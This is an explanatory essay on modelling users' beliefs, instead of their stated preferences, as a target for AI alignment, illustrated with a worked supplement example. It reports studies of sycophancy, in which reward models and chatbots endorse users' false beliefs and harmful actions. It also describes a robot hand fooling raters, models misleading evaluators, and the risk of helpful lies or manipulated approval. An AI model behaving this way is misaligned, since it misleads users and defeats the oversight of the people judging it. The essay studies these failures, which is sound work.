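# Modelling a user's beliefs, instead of stated preferences, as a target for AI alignment

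## Stated preferences, beliefs and Bayes' rule

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people want and value. Developers of chat assistants mostly use stated preferences for this. People compare two answers and say which they prefer, and the developers train the assistant to give more answers like the preferred ones.

People's preferences depend partly on their beliefs, some of which are false. This raises the question of whether developers should train an assistant to satisfy what a user says they want, or to represent what the user believes and help make those beliefs more accurate. The second kind of assistant would keep an explicit model of the user's beliefs, with a probability for each and a record of the evidence behind it. The user could read the model, and training would reward accuracy, whereas it now rewards approval.

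In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) describes a person who values smoking only because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health. He leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke. An AI that followed only the person's stated preference would help, while one that also modelled the belief behind it could at least discuss that belief with them.

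### How comparisons become a reward

The standard way to train on stated preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and human raters say which of two answers they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single number, so that the numbers predict the raters' choices. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which r(A) is the reward of answer A:

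P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the rewards are equal, the rater has a 50% chance of picking A. The chance rises to 73% if A's reward is one point higher, and to 88% if it is two points higher. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*).

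This procedure does not record why a rater chose an answer. A vote for answer A may mean that A is true, or only that A matches what the rater already thought, and the reward model receives the same vote either way. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to the underlying assumption that people choose by maximising some inner reward, with some noise. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so an analysis should not stop at preferences. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists raters' prior beliefs among the sources of systematic error in training. Collecting more comparisons does not remove an error that raters share.

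*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) separates stated preferences, which the user reports, from revealed preferences, which best explain what the user does, and from deep preferences, which would best satisfy the user's deeper values and commitments. The smoker asks for cigarettes and buys them, so the stated and revealed preferences agree. Only the deep preference conflicts with them, because the smoker is wrong about what smoking does to the lungs.

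### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or validate the user regardless of the evidence. Some researchers also use the word for excessive praise or emotional validation. Shapira and colleagues use a narrower measure, which is how often an assistant endorses a false belief signalled in the user's message. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) argue that the tendency comes from RLHF, because users often give high ratings to replies they find agreeable.

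The formula above shows how a small bias in the scores can make a model agree with mistaken users more often. Suppose that before RLHF a model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time and corrects them otherwise, and that every agreeing answer earns exactly one point more than every correcting answer. With β set to 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, about 2.7, which raises the rate of agreement from 20% to about 40%. A model that almost never agreed before training would hardly change, because very small odds multiplied by 2.7 are still small.

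Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models carry such a bias. They took factual questions and added a wrong belief on the user's part, for instance by having the user suggest an incorrect answer. For each prompt they generated 128 replies, half under instructions to endorse the mistake and half under instructions to correct it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the replies that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average than those that corrected it. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidate answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on those where correction had.

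The reward favoured the truth on most of these prompts, so RLHF does not always reward flattery. The replies were also written for the test, so the 30–40% figure measures how often reward models score flattery higher, not how often a deployed assistant flatters users. Still, the reward favoured misleading about a third of mistaken users, which is a large share.

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction within RLHF that subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They prove that this penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. But applying it requires detecting when an answer agrees with the user, and they point out that users often leave their stance implicit and that soft endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality. The method therefore still requires some estimate of what the user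 believes.

### Credence, evidence and the odds

Philosophers and statisticians use credences to represent degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* defines a credence as a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident a person is in a proposition. Someone who is 70% sure that they switched off the gas has a credence of 0.7 that they did.

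Suppose a user is wondering whether a dietary supplement prevents colds, and gives it a 0.2 chance of working. This is their *prior*, the credence they hold before seeing a given piece of evidence. Then a friend reports taking the supplement all winter without catching a cold. People sometimes get through a winter without a cold anyway, so the report proves little on its own. Its strength as evidence depends on how much more likely it would be if the supplement works than if it does not. If a friend would report this 60% of the time when the supplement works and 20% of the time when it does not, the *likelihood ratio* is 60/20, or 3. The user's credence after taking the report into account is the *posterior*.

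Bayes' rule connects them. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, use its proportional form, in which the posterior for a hypothesis is proportional to its prior times the probability of the data under that hypothesis. Write that down once for "it works" and once for "it does not work", divide the first line by the second, and the unknown constant cancels:

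posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance for divided by the chance against, so a credence of 0.2 is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. Odds of *a* to *b* are a credence of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Now suppose another friend sends a report of the same strength, and the user treats it as independent of the earlier one.

| Stage | Odds that it works | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 1 to 4 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
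| After one report | 1 × 3 to 4, or 3 to 4 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 |
| After two reports | 3 × 3 to 4, or 9 to 4 | 9/13 ≈ 0.69 |

Two anecdotes have moved the user from doubting the supplement to thinking it probably works. The arithmetic is correct at each step, but the last step assumes that the two friends' reports are independent. If the second friend was only repeating the first friend's story, the second report adds no information, its likelihood ratio is 1, and the user should have stayed at 0.43.

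Suppose an assistant now offers this user two answers, one encouraging and one sceptical, and asks which is better. The user may well pick the encouraging one. RLHF would keep only that choice. It would discard the 0.69, the two friends' reports and the assumption that those reports were independent. Of these, the assumption is most worth checking.

### What the proposal asks for

The proposal starts with a structured belief model, which keeps the information that the vote discards. The model is an explicit record of the user's claims, credences, evidence and sources, and of the links between them. A common format is a Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which. For the supplement, the record would hold the claim, the credence of 0.69, both reports with their strengths, and a note that the user counts the reports as separate.

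The assistant then shows this record to the user, who can correct it, for example by saying "I'd say 50-50" or "actually, they both got it from the same podcast". Language models already carry a picture of the user, but it is implicit in their internal activity, which ordinary users cannot access. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) studies this picture and warns that a model may act on a judgement about the user without stating it. This is also a problem for the proposal, because an assistant could display one model of the user and act on another.

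The remaining part is training for accuracy using a scoring rule, a formula that grades a probability against the actual outcome. But accuracy can mean more than one thing here.

*Fidelity* is how closely the AI's model of the user matches what the user believes. *Truth-accuracy* is how closely the user's credences match the facts. Suppose that the supplement does nothing, but the user's credence that it works is 0.69, and the assistant has recorded 0.69. Fidelity is perfect, but truth-accuracy is poor. If the user then comes across a large clinical trial and drops to 0.05 without telling the assistant, the record stays at 0.69, so truth-accuracy is now good and fidelity is poor.

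The accuracy of an AI's own beliefs is separate from how accurately it models the user's. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses scoring rules to train language models to state how confident they are in their own answers. A model trained this way might correctly give the claim about the supplement a probability of 0.02 and still fail to predict that the user gives it 0.69.

Modelling a user's beliefs accurately is different from aiming to tell the truth, and the distinction matters because a system that does only the first is well equipped to flatter. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, the sycophantic chatbot works out which reply would most raise the user's credence in the view the user has just voiced, and sends it. It can do this only because it has a good model of the user's beliefs.

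### Where the idea comes from

The methods come from Bayesian cognitive science, which models human thinking as approximate probabilistic inference. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) surveys twenty-five years of this work, including recent systems in which a language model translates ordinary sentences into a probabilistic program. Such a program describes how a situation could come about by chance, and can be run backwards to infer causes. Given that Val and Gale lost a canoe race to Sam and Kay, such a system can estimate how strong Sam is or how hard Sam tried, and its estimates are close to people's. Tenenbaum calls the work preliminary. Its purpose is to explain thinking and build more human-like AI, and it does not include training assistants on the accuracy of a user's beliefs.

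Epistemic utility theory, which assigns a value to a set of credences, provides a philosophical basis for aiming at accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* explains one position in the theory, that accuracy is the basic virtue of a credence and any other virtue must derive from it. Research on sycophancy gives a reason to apply this aim to users' beliefs. Batista and Griffiths show that a user who mistakes an agreeable chatbot's examples for independent evidence can become more confident without getting closer to the truth, and a satisfaction rating would not detect this.

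In an informal precursor, the 2018 forum post *Policy Alignment*, Abram Demski argued that an AI could know a person's values perfectly and still be misaligned with that person if it pursued those values according to its own beliefs. For example, an AI that has learned only people's values will carry out a plan it expects to go well, even if they expect it to go badly and there is no time to find out who is right. Demski wanted an AI that would hold back in this case, because people would want it to, given their own beliefs.

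Demski partly accepts the objection that human beliefs are often bad, but replies that people can learn, and that someone who trusts an algorithm's output above their own judgement would want the AI to use that output. A commenter argued that if the AI knows the winning lottery numbers, it should surely buy the ticket, even though the owner, who does not know this, would object. Demski answered that an owner who has reason to think the AI unreliable about lottery tickets has no reason to want the purchase. Both seem right about their own case, and the cases differ in whether the owner has good grounds to trust the AI. The post has no procedure for making the owner's beliefs more accurate, which the later proposal adds.

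### The nearest published versions

No single work states the whole proposal. Several recent ones have a large piece of it.

*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) has the closest mechanism. It stores credences outside the language model and changes them only through Bayesian updates, so anyone can audit how an opinion changed. However, the opinions belong to simulated agents, not to a user. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) builds a small Bayesian network around a proposition, with four related beliefs proposed by a language model, but it also simulates the person, and its subject is how persuasion works. *BASIS* (2026) tests a situation like the smoker's. It simulates users whose instructions rest on a hidden false belief, which they keep acting on when their fixes fail.

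Other works share the aim but approach it differently. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) suggests that alignment could prioritise people's long-term epistemic goods, including true and justified beliefs. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, want to govern how AI changes people over time and ask that the changes be "epistemically grounded", but they mean changes in preferences. De Font-Reaulx puts beliefs and values into one network to infer the values. *Epistemic Alignment* (2025), despite its title, is about how users want an assistant to deliver knowledge to them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who make the most thorough case against preferences as a target, would replace them with norms that suit the assistant's social role, such as the ideal of a good assistant. They leave open whether such an assistant would track its user's beliefs.

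## How mistaken beliefs distort stated preferences

The case for modelling a user's beliefs rests on a short argument:

1. What a person prefers to do depends on what they value and on what they believe.
2. People often hold false beliefs when they give feedback.
3. Training on that feedback passes the effects of the false beliefs on to the assistant.
4. Developers should therefore represent people's beliefs separately from their values.

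Experiments and proofs are relevant to the first three claims. The final recommendation needs a separate argument, because someone could accept everything before it and still choose another remedy, such as training on the preferences people would have if they knew more.

### How a belief changes a preference

Decision theorists usually write the value of an action as an average over the ways the world might be. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give the standard formula, which comes from the statistician Leonard Savage:

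value of an action = sum over all states of (credence in the state × utility of the outcome in that state)

Utility measures how much the user likes an outcome. Suppose the user loses 1.5 units of utility by buying the supplement from the earlier example and gains 3 units if it works. If the user's credence that it works is *c*, buying has an expected utility of 3*c* − 1.5, and not buying has a utility of 0.

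| What the user believes about the friends' reports | Credence that it works | Value of buying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 0.69 | 3 × 0.69 − 1.5 = 0.57 | Buy |
| The second repeats the first | 0.43 | 3 × 0.43 − 1.5 = −0.21 | Don't buy |

The price and the user's dislike of colds are the same in both rows. Only the belief about the second friend differs, and that difference is enough to move the user past the break-even point of 0.5. If the supplement does nothing, the user who buys it loses the full 1.5 units. A developer who saw only the purchase might attribute it to an unusually strong dislike of colds, which is one reason beliefs and values are hard to separate in data.

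The most important assumption behind Savage's formula is that how much a person likes an outcome does not depend on which state of the world produced it. Benavoli and colleagues do not rely on this assumption. They use people's choices to estimate the overall value of each action, without splitting that value into probabilities and utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt more broadly that the formula describes how people choose. People react to how a question is framed, weigh losses more than gains, and misjudge very high and very low probabilities. These errors are systematic, so random noise does not describe them.

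Some distortions in feedback are also unrelated to beliefs. A rater who cannot rank two answers but has to pick one may pick the other next time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a rater will look irrational to a system that learns from the choices, although the rater has made no mistake. This is consistent with the argument for modelling beliefs, which requires only that changing a belief can change a preference while the values stay fixed, as the supplement example shows.

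### Do beliefs change the feedback people give?

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues tested how raters' beliefs about what the trained system will be able to do affect their stated preferences. They imagine a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer a clip of the car taking the short road. If the trained car drives imperfectly, training on that preference will have taught it to take a road where it may go over the edge.

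Standard models of feedback leave this out. One common model assumes that raters add up the rewards they see in each clip. Another assumes that they judge each action as if the system would behave optimally from then on. Dandekar and colleagues replace optimal behaviour with whatever behaviour the rater expects:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(S(A) − S(B)))

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula. S(A) adds up how much better each action in clip A is than what the system would do on average from the same position, assuming the system behaves as the rater expects. Later actions count for less. α measures how consistently the rater picks the clip with the higher score.

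A small example from the same work shows how a wrong expectation can distort a preference. A safe action always earns 0. A risky action leads to a second decision, where the system earns 10 if it chooses well and loses 10 if it chooses badly. A rater who thinks the system will choose well 90% of the time values the risky action at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, and so prefers it. If the trained system chooses well only 40% of the time, the risky action is worth −2, so the rater has preferred the worse action even though their goals are right.

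The human study had 259 participants, recruited online and assigned at random to three groups. One group watched a video of a simulated self-driving car obeying the law and overtaking safely, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that would be dangerous if the car carried it out imperfectly, and the other showed slower, more cautious driving.

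People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen the safe drive did (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis covers 138 people because many others failed the attention checks and the researchers trimmed the groups to equal size. It uses only answers in which participants reported extremely high confidence.

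Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group simply cared more about safety already. But a crash video might also remind people how much they dislike crashes, which would change what they attend to more than what they believe about the car. The written comments are weak evidence that beliefs did change, since participants who had seen the crash described the car's abilities less favourably. Overall, the study modestly supports the claim that beliefs affect feedback. It does not show how often real raters are wrong, because there was no true answer about how well the car would eventually drive.

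Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite two studies in which raters were wrong about what they were judging. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding it, so the raters approved. In the other study, language models led human evaluators with limited time or expertise to overrate answers and programs.

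Errors about the wider world are common too. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites surveys in which the typical respondent in a rich country underestimates the share of the world's children who are vaccinated and overestimates extreme poverty. A rater with these beliefs may well mark down a correct answer because it looks wrong.

### How training passes the mistake on

Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on how much harm a rater's mistake can do. Let δ be the size of the error in the rater's estimate of how good one action is in one situation. Let γ, a number below 1, be the weight of a reward that arrives one step later. Then:

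return after training ≥ best achievable return − δ / (1 − γ)

An error of size δ can reverse a preference between two actions only if their values are within δ of each other. Choosing the wrong action therefore loses at most δ in value each time the situation comes up. Even if it came up at every step, the total discounted loss would be at most δ/(1 − γ). For an error of 1, the loss is at most 10 when γ = 0.9 and at most 100 when γ = 0.99. If the rater makes several errors, δ is the size of the largest one.

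The proof covers a simple case in which raters compare single steps and never choose at random, and the system can learn a separate choice for every situation and obeys every preference. The result is also only an upper bound, since an error that doesn't reverse any preference does no harm.

To see what happens in a less tidy case, they simulated an agent crossing a 7-by-7 grid. Reaching the goal earned 200 points, stepping off a cliff lost 200 and every other step cost 1. The agent made a random move some fraction of the time, whatever it had learned. A simulated rater judged 100 random journeys while assuming a particular rate of random moves, which could be wrong. These were the average returns after training:

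| Random moves the rater assumed | None in fact | 10% in fact | 30% in fact | 50% in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

In three of the four columns, the rater with the correct assumption produced the best agent. When the agent was clumsy but the rater assumed perfect control, the agent learned to walk close to the cliffs and often fell. In the 10% column, however, a rater who wrongly assumed no random moves produced an agent that scored 3.11, compared with 1.47 under the correct assumption. Accurate beliefs therefore do not always produce the most useful feedback. The theory allows for this because it defines a rater's ideal belief as the one that leads to the best trained agent, whether or not it is true.

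Chat assistants raise a related problem, because the user's mistake is often about their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48 percentage points higher. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where people had asked whether they behaved badly and the community had decided that they did. They endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models included GPT-4o, so the rates describe an earlier generation of assistants.

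The same work includes three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were afterwards about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in a conflict that someone else had described.

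Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality across the experiments. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Training on those quality ratings would favour the replies that had left people surer of themselves and less willing to reconcile.

Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings, so that last step is an inference, but a reasonable one given the bias that Shapira and colleagues found in real reward models. The experiments also compared only approving and disapproving replies, because participants tended to read neutral ones as approval. A Reddit verdict is a weaker standard of truth than a clinical trial. The preference may also not be universal, since at least one other study has found that users do not prefer more sycophancy.

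### Recovering values from mistaken feedback

If someone knew what a rater believed, they could in principle work backwards from the feedback to the rater's values. In the robot-hand case, the raters thought they saw the hand grasp the ball, so their approval would count in favour of grasping it rather than hovering in front of it. Lang and Forré turn this idea into a mathematical theory.

Their human belief model starts with a list of features that the person cares about. For each thing the AI might do, the model records how strongly each feature is really present. For each thing the person might observe, it records how strongly the person *believes* each feature to be present. It can also include prior knowledge about what the person's values could be. Both the true value of a behaviour and the person's score for it are then weighted sums:

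true value = sum of (actual strength of each feature × how much the person values it)

score = sum of (believed strength of each feature × how much the person values it)

The weights are the same in both lines, so a learner who knows the believed strengths can solve for the weights from the scores, then apply those weights to the actual strengths.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, an evaluator values working code at 1 and a security hole at −5, and the learner knows neither number. The evaluator scores two programs that both work and both have a security hole, but overlooks the hole in program A.

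| Program | Actual features | What the evaluator believes | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works, has a hole | Works | 1 | −4 |
| B | Works, has a hole | Works, has a hole | −4 | −4 |

Ordinary reward learning would treat program A's score of 1 as its true value and so reward insecure code. A learner that accounts for what the evaluator believed can infer from A that working code is worth 1, and from B that a security hole is worth −5. It can then calculate that A is worth −4, even though the evaluator never noticed the hole in A.

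If the evaluator had scored only program A, any value for security holes, even a positive one, would have fit the score equally well. Lang and Forré call this leftover uncertainty the *ambiguity*. To find it, they take every change to the weights that would leave all of the person's scores the same, and ask how much each would alter the true value of what the AI can do.

A belief model is *complete* when the ambiguity is zero. The main theorem guarantees this if, for every behaviour, the actual features are a sum of multiples of feature patterns that the person believes they have seen. Program B satisfies this condition for program A, because the features the evaluator believes B has are the features A actually has. The condition is also necessary if we know nothing about the person's values in advance.

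In practice, the evaluator has to notice each kind of problem at least some of the time, but does not have to understand everything. Prior knowledge can make up for some missing observations. In another example, a learner can work out how much a child values four features of stories, such as scariness and moral lessons, from her scores for four stories. If the learner already knows that her liking for scary stories is exactly the opposite of her liking for moral lessons, it needs only three.

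Nobody has an exact list of the features a person thinks in, so the theory also allows an imperfect substitute for the person's real belief model. One model *covers* another if it can reproduce every pairing of true values and scores that the other can. A covering model that is also complete leads to the right values even though it differs from the real one. However, it leaves at least as much ambiguity as the real model, so it may need more varied feedback.

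Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from the internal activity of a large AI model, which may already contain most of the concepts people use. Imitating the evaluator's failures to notice things is harder. For this, they propose prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and have not tested it.

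This is the best support for separating beliefs from values, because it shows that doing so can correct an error that more feedback of the same kind would repeat. But the theory assumes the person's beliefs are known, and a real developer doesn't know them. It also covers a narrower kind of belief than the proposal needs. These are beliefs about what an AI has done, represented as feature strengths instead of credences and used only to infer the person's values. The theory includes no way to make them more accurate.

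### Other ways to fix the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that stated preferences are a poor target, but draw a different conclusion. They object that preferences change over time and differ between contexts, so it is unclear what aligning with "a person's preferences" would mean. They also object that expected utility theory covers how to pursue preferences but not which preferences are acceptable. They doubt that cataloguing human biases would repair the standard approach, because the list might miss important ones. A learner cannot safely infer the biases itself either, because the same behaviour may fit both a person who pursues their goals imperfectly and one who systematically works against them.

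These criticisms also apply to a belief model. A system that explains a purchase by a credence of 0.69 and a utility of 3 still treats the user as someone who maximises expected utility. If people construct their preferences on the spot from reasons and values, there may be no stable credence and utility to find.

Their own alternative is norms that fit the assistant's role, which would vary from system to system. A system with a narrow job would follow standards specific to that task, and the people affected by each system would negotiate its norms. These norms are not a belief target, since a role does not specify what the user believes or how accurate their beliefs should be. But the two ideas may overlap, since a good pharmacist would probably ask why a customer expects a supplement to work, and a norm modelled on the pharmacist would require the assistant to learn something about the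 customer's beliefs.

A simpler approach is to keep preferences as the target, but use the ones the user would have if they knew the facts. For example, a smoker who thinks smoking is harmless would presumably not want to smoke if they knew it was harmful. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this for humanity as a whole, called *coherent extrapolated volition*, which aims at what people would want if they knew more and were more rational.

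Kazeev and Phan consider a practical version, in which an assistant asks users what they would prefer if a belief turned out to be false. They call this a real but partial improvement, because the user's existing beliefs may shape the answer. Accuracy would also still depend on someone's preferences, whereas Kazeev and Phan think it should depend on the facts. They want developers to make factual accuracy a fixed requirement and to test it with forecasting scores and checks on whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

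Their first point is the stronger one. Asking a confident believer to imagine being wrong is not a reliable way to find out what they would want. But an assistant can also work out an informed preference without asking, by keeping the user's utilities and replacing the user's credence with a better one. With a credence of 0.02 that the supplement works, buying is worth 3 × 0.02 − 1.5 = −1.44, so the informed user would not buy. The assistant can do this calculation only if it already has the user's beliefs and values as separate quantities. Informed preferences are therefore less of an alternative to a belief model than they seem, and the main disagreement is whether the assistant should act on the corrected belief without telling the user or discuss it with them.

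Kazeev and Phan's requirement applies to the assistant's own accuracy, and an accurate assistant can still leave its user misinformed. They warn that a system graded only on outcomes might learn to tell helpful lies, such as exaggerating how well a treatment works so that patients stick to it, so they make honesty a limit that no good outcome can override. A system that tries to improve a user's beliefs would need the same limit, because a false claim can sometimes push a mistaken credence in the right direction.

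### Whose beliefs should a helper act on?

Suppose the assistant's credence that the supplement works is 0.02 and the user's is 0.69. Buying it is worth −1.44 under the assistant's credence and 0.57 under the user's. Both figures use the user's values, so the assistant could know those values perfectly and still not know what to do.

The standard formal model of helpfulness, the *assistance game*, does not settle the matter either. In this model, a human and a robot share one utility function, but only the human knows it, so the robot has to learn it from what the human does. In a well-known version, the robot can act, do nothing or defer to the human, who can then approve the action or switch the robot off. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot will always stay under the supervision of a fully rational human. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot must at least represent its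 uncertainty about what the human wants.

These results are about uncertainty over values. A user who insists on buying the supplement may be reasoning well from a false belief. A robot that has no uncertainty about the facts or the user's values can't distinguish this from irrationality, so it has less reason to defer. Lang and Forré note that researchers have extended assistance games to cases where neither player sees the whole situation. Disagreements like this one arise naturally in those games.

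In *Policy Alignment*, Demski argues that a robot should take the action with the highest expected utility according to the human's probabilities and utilities. The robot should use its own beliefs only to estimate what the human believes and wants. Demski originally called this idea "policy approval".

Demski's rule challenges the belief-modelling proposal because it makes separating beliefs from values unnecessary. Many different pairs of credences and utilities lead to the same choices, and any of those pairs will do under the rule. Demski asks why an AI should separate a person's beliefs from their preferences only to discard the beliefs. This objection works against an AI that would replace the user's beliefs with its own without telling them. It is weaker against an AI meant to show the user what they seem to believe, since that requires a separate record of their beliefs.

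The objection about the winning lottery numbers is that following the human's beliefs wastes whatever the AI knows that the human does not. Demski's answer depends on what the human believes *about the AI*. In the supplement example, suppose the user thinks the assistant would advise against the supplement 90% of the time if it did not work and 20% of the time if it did. Advice against it then has a likelihood ratio of 20/90, which lowers the user's odds that it works from 9:4 to 1:2. At that credence, 0.33, the user would not want to buy it. Now suppose the user thinks the assistant is barely better than guessing, and would advise against the supplement 60% of the time if it did not work and 50% of the time if it did. The same advice lowers their credence only to 0.65, and they would still want to buy it. Under Demski's rule, the assistant should not buy the supplement for the first user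 but should buy it for the second.

Demski argued that people would have no reason to trust an AI that simply happened to have a perfectly accurate picture of the world, and might reasonably decide that it was overconfident and shut it down. The commenter who raised the lottery case, still not fully satisfied, answered that they would be happy with such an AI if it also had the right values, even if it could not justify its picture of the world to anyone. The commenter judges an AI by its results, while Demski judges it by whether people have good grounds to rely on it. Demski's standard is more usable until there is some way to check that an AI's picture of the world is accurate.

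A rule that follows the user's own probabilities has a weakness, though, because it would also follow the user's trust, which can be misplaced. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", and in one experiment the people who saw their adviser as more objective were also more strongly swayed by flattery. The same commenter pointed out that if the AI may explain its plan and then act on the approval it wins, it is aligning itself with something it can manipulate.

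Another commenter suggested, as a compromise, that the AI normally act on the human's values and its own beliefs, but stop and ask whenever its choice differed too much from what the human would approve. In the supplement example, before placing or dropping the order, the assistant would tell the user that it thinks the supplement almost certainly does not work, and ask whether the two friends might have heard the same story. To ask that question, it needs a record of the user's reasons as well as their credence.

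## What an explicit model of a person's beliefs contains

A structured belief model needs enough detail for someone to recalculate the user's credence from it. For a single claim, that takes five kinds of entry:

| Part | In the supplement example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The supplement prevents colds |
| Credence | 0.2 before the friends' reports, 0.69 after both |
| Evidence | Two reports of a winter without colds |
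| Sources and their assumed reliability | Two friends, each three times as likely to give such a report if the supplement works |
| Dependencies | Both reports depend on whether the supplement works, and neither depends on the other |

Simpler records leave out some of this information. A list of facts about the user might include "has two friends who take a supplement", without showing how strongly the user holds any belief or how the beliefs are linked. A text summary could add a reason, as in "the user is fairly optimistic about a supplement because two friends had good results". But it would not give that optimism a number or specify how optimistic the user should be after learning that one friend was joking. A language model's hidden state, its internal activity during a conversation, may contain all of this information, but not as entries that the user could correct.

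With an explicit model, the user can delete one friend's report and the assistant can recompute the credence, which falls from 0.69 to 0.43. Inferring the model's entries from what a user says and does is a harder problem.

### The supplement as a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network can be used to calculate probabilities from these entries. Each variable, or *node*, has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the variables with arrows into it. The arrows cannot form a loop. The probability that every variable has a particular value is the product of the matching entries, one from each table.

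The user's network has three nodes, with an arrow from "works" to each report. Reading the vertical bar as "given":

P(works, report 1, report 2) = P(works) × P(report 1 | works) × P(report 2 | works)

Now suppose that both friends had read the same article, and that each was repeating its story of a winter without colds instead of describing their own. The correct network then has a fourth node, the article, between the claim and the reports:

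P(works, article, report 1, report 2) = P(works) × P(article | works) × P(report 1 | article) × P(report 2 | article)

Say that such an article appears 60% of the time if the supplement works and 20% of the time if it does not, and that the friends repeat it whenever it appears and otherwise say nothing. The two networks give different answers for the same pair of reports:

| Network | Works, and both friends report | Doesn't work, and both friends report | Credence that it works |
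|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reports | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.072 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032 | 0.072 / 0.104 ≈ 0.69 |
| Shared article | 0.2 × 0.6 × 1 × 1 = 0.12 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.16 | 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 0.43 |

In the second network, the first report already reveals that the article exists, so the other friend's report adds nothing.

Sources often overlap only partly, and the network can represent that too. Suppose each friend gives a favourable report 90% of the time if the article appears and 10% of the time if it doesn't. If the article appears with probability 0.625 when the claim is true and 0.125 when it is false, one report still has a likelihood ratio of 3, but two reports raise the credence only to 0.54.

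The model can also include a node for a source's reliability. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the article is an advertisement, which would contain the same story whether or not the supplement works. The story then appears 80% of the time if the supplement works and 60% of the time if it does not, so reading it raises the credence that the supplement works only from 0.2 to 0.25. It also lowers the source's estimated reliability, because the probability that the article is an advertisement rises from 0.5 to 0.78.

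The structure matters because many different mistakes can produce the same credence. Here are three users who all give the supplement 0.69:

- Ana started at 0.2 and counted one article twice.
- Ben started at 0.43 and heard one report with a likelihood ratio of 3.
- Caro started at 0.2 and heard one report, but thinks a friend would give it 90% of the time if the supplement worked and only 10% of the time if it did not.

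An assistant that knew only the number could not tell the three people apart. If it knew only that they preferred an encouraging answer, it would know even less, since any credence above 0.5 could explain that preference. With the networks, it can ask Ana where her friends heard the story, ask Ben why he was hopeful to begin with, and point out to Caro that many people get through a winter without a cold anyway.

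The record of Ana's beliefs should keep her own network and her 0.69, even after the assistant has found the error, because the corrected version describes beliefs she does not hold. The corrected figure of 0.43 is the credence her evidence supports, but it is still much too high if the supplement does nothing.

### Recording what the user says

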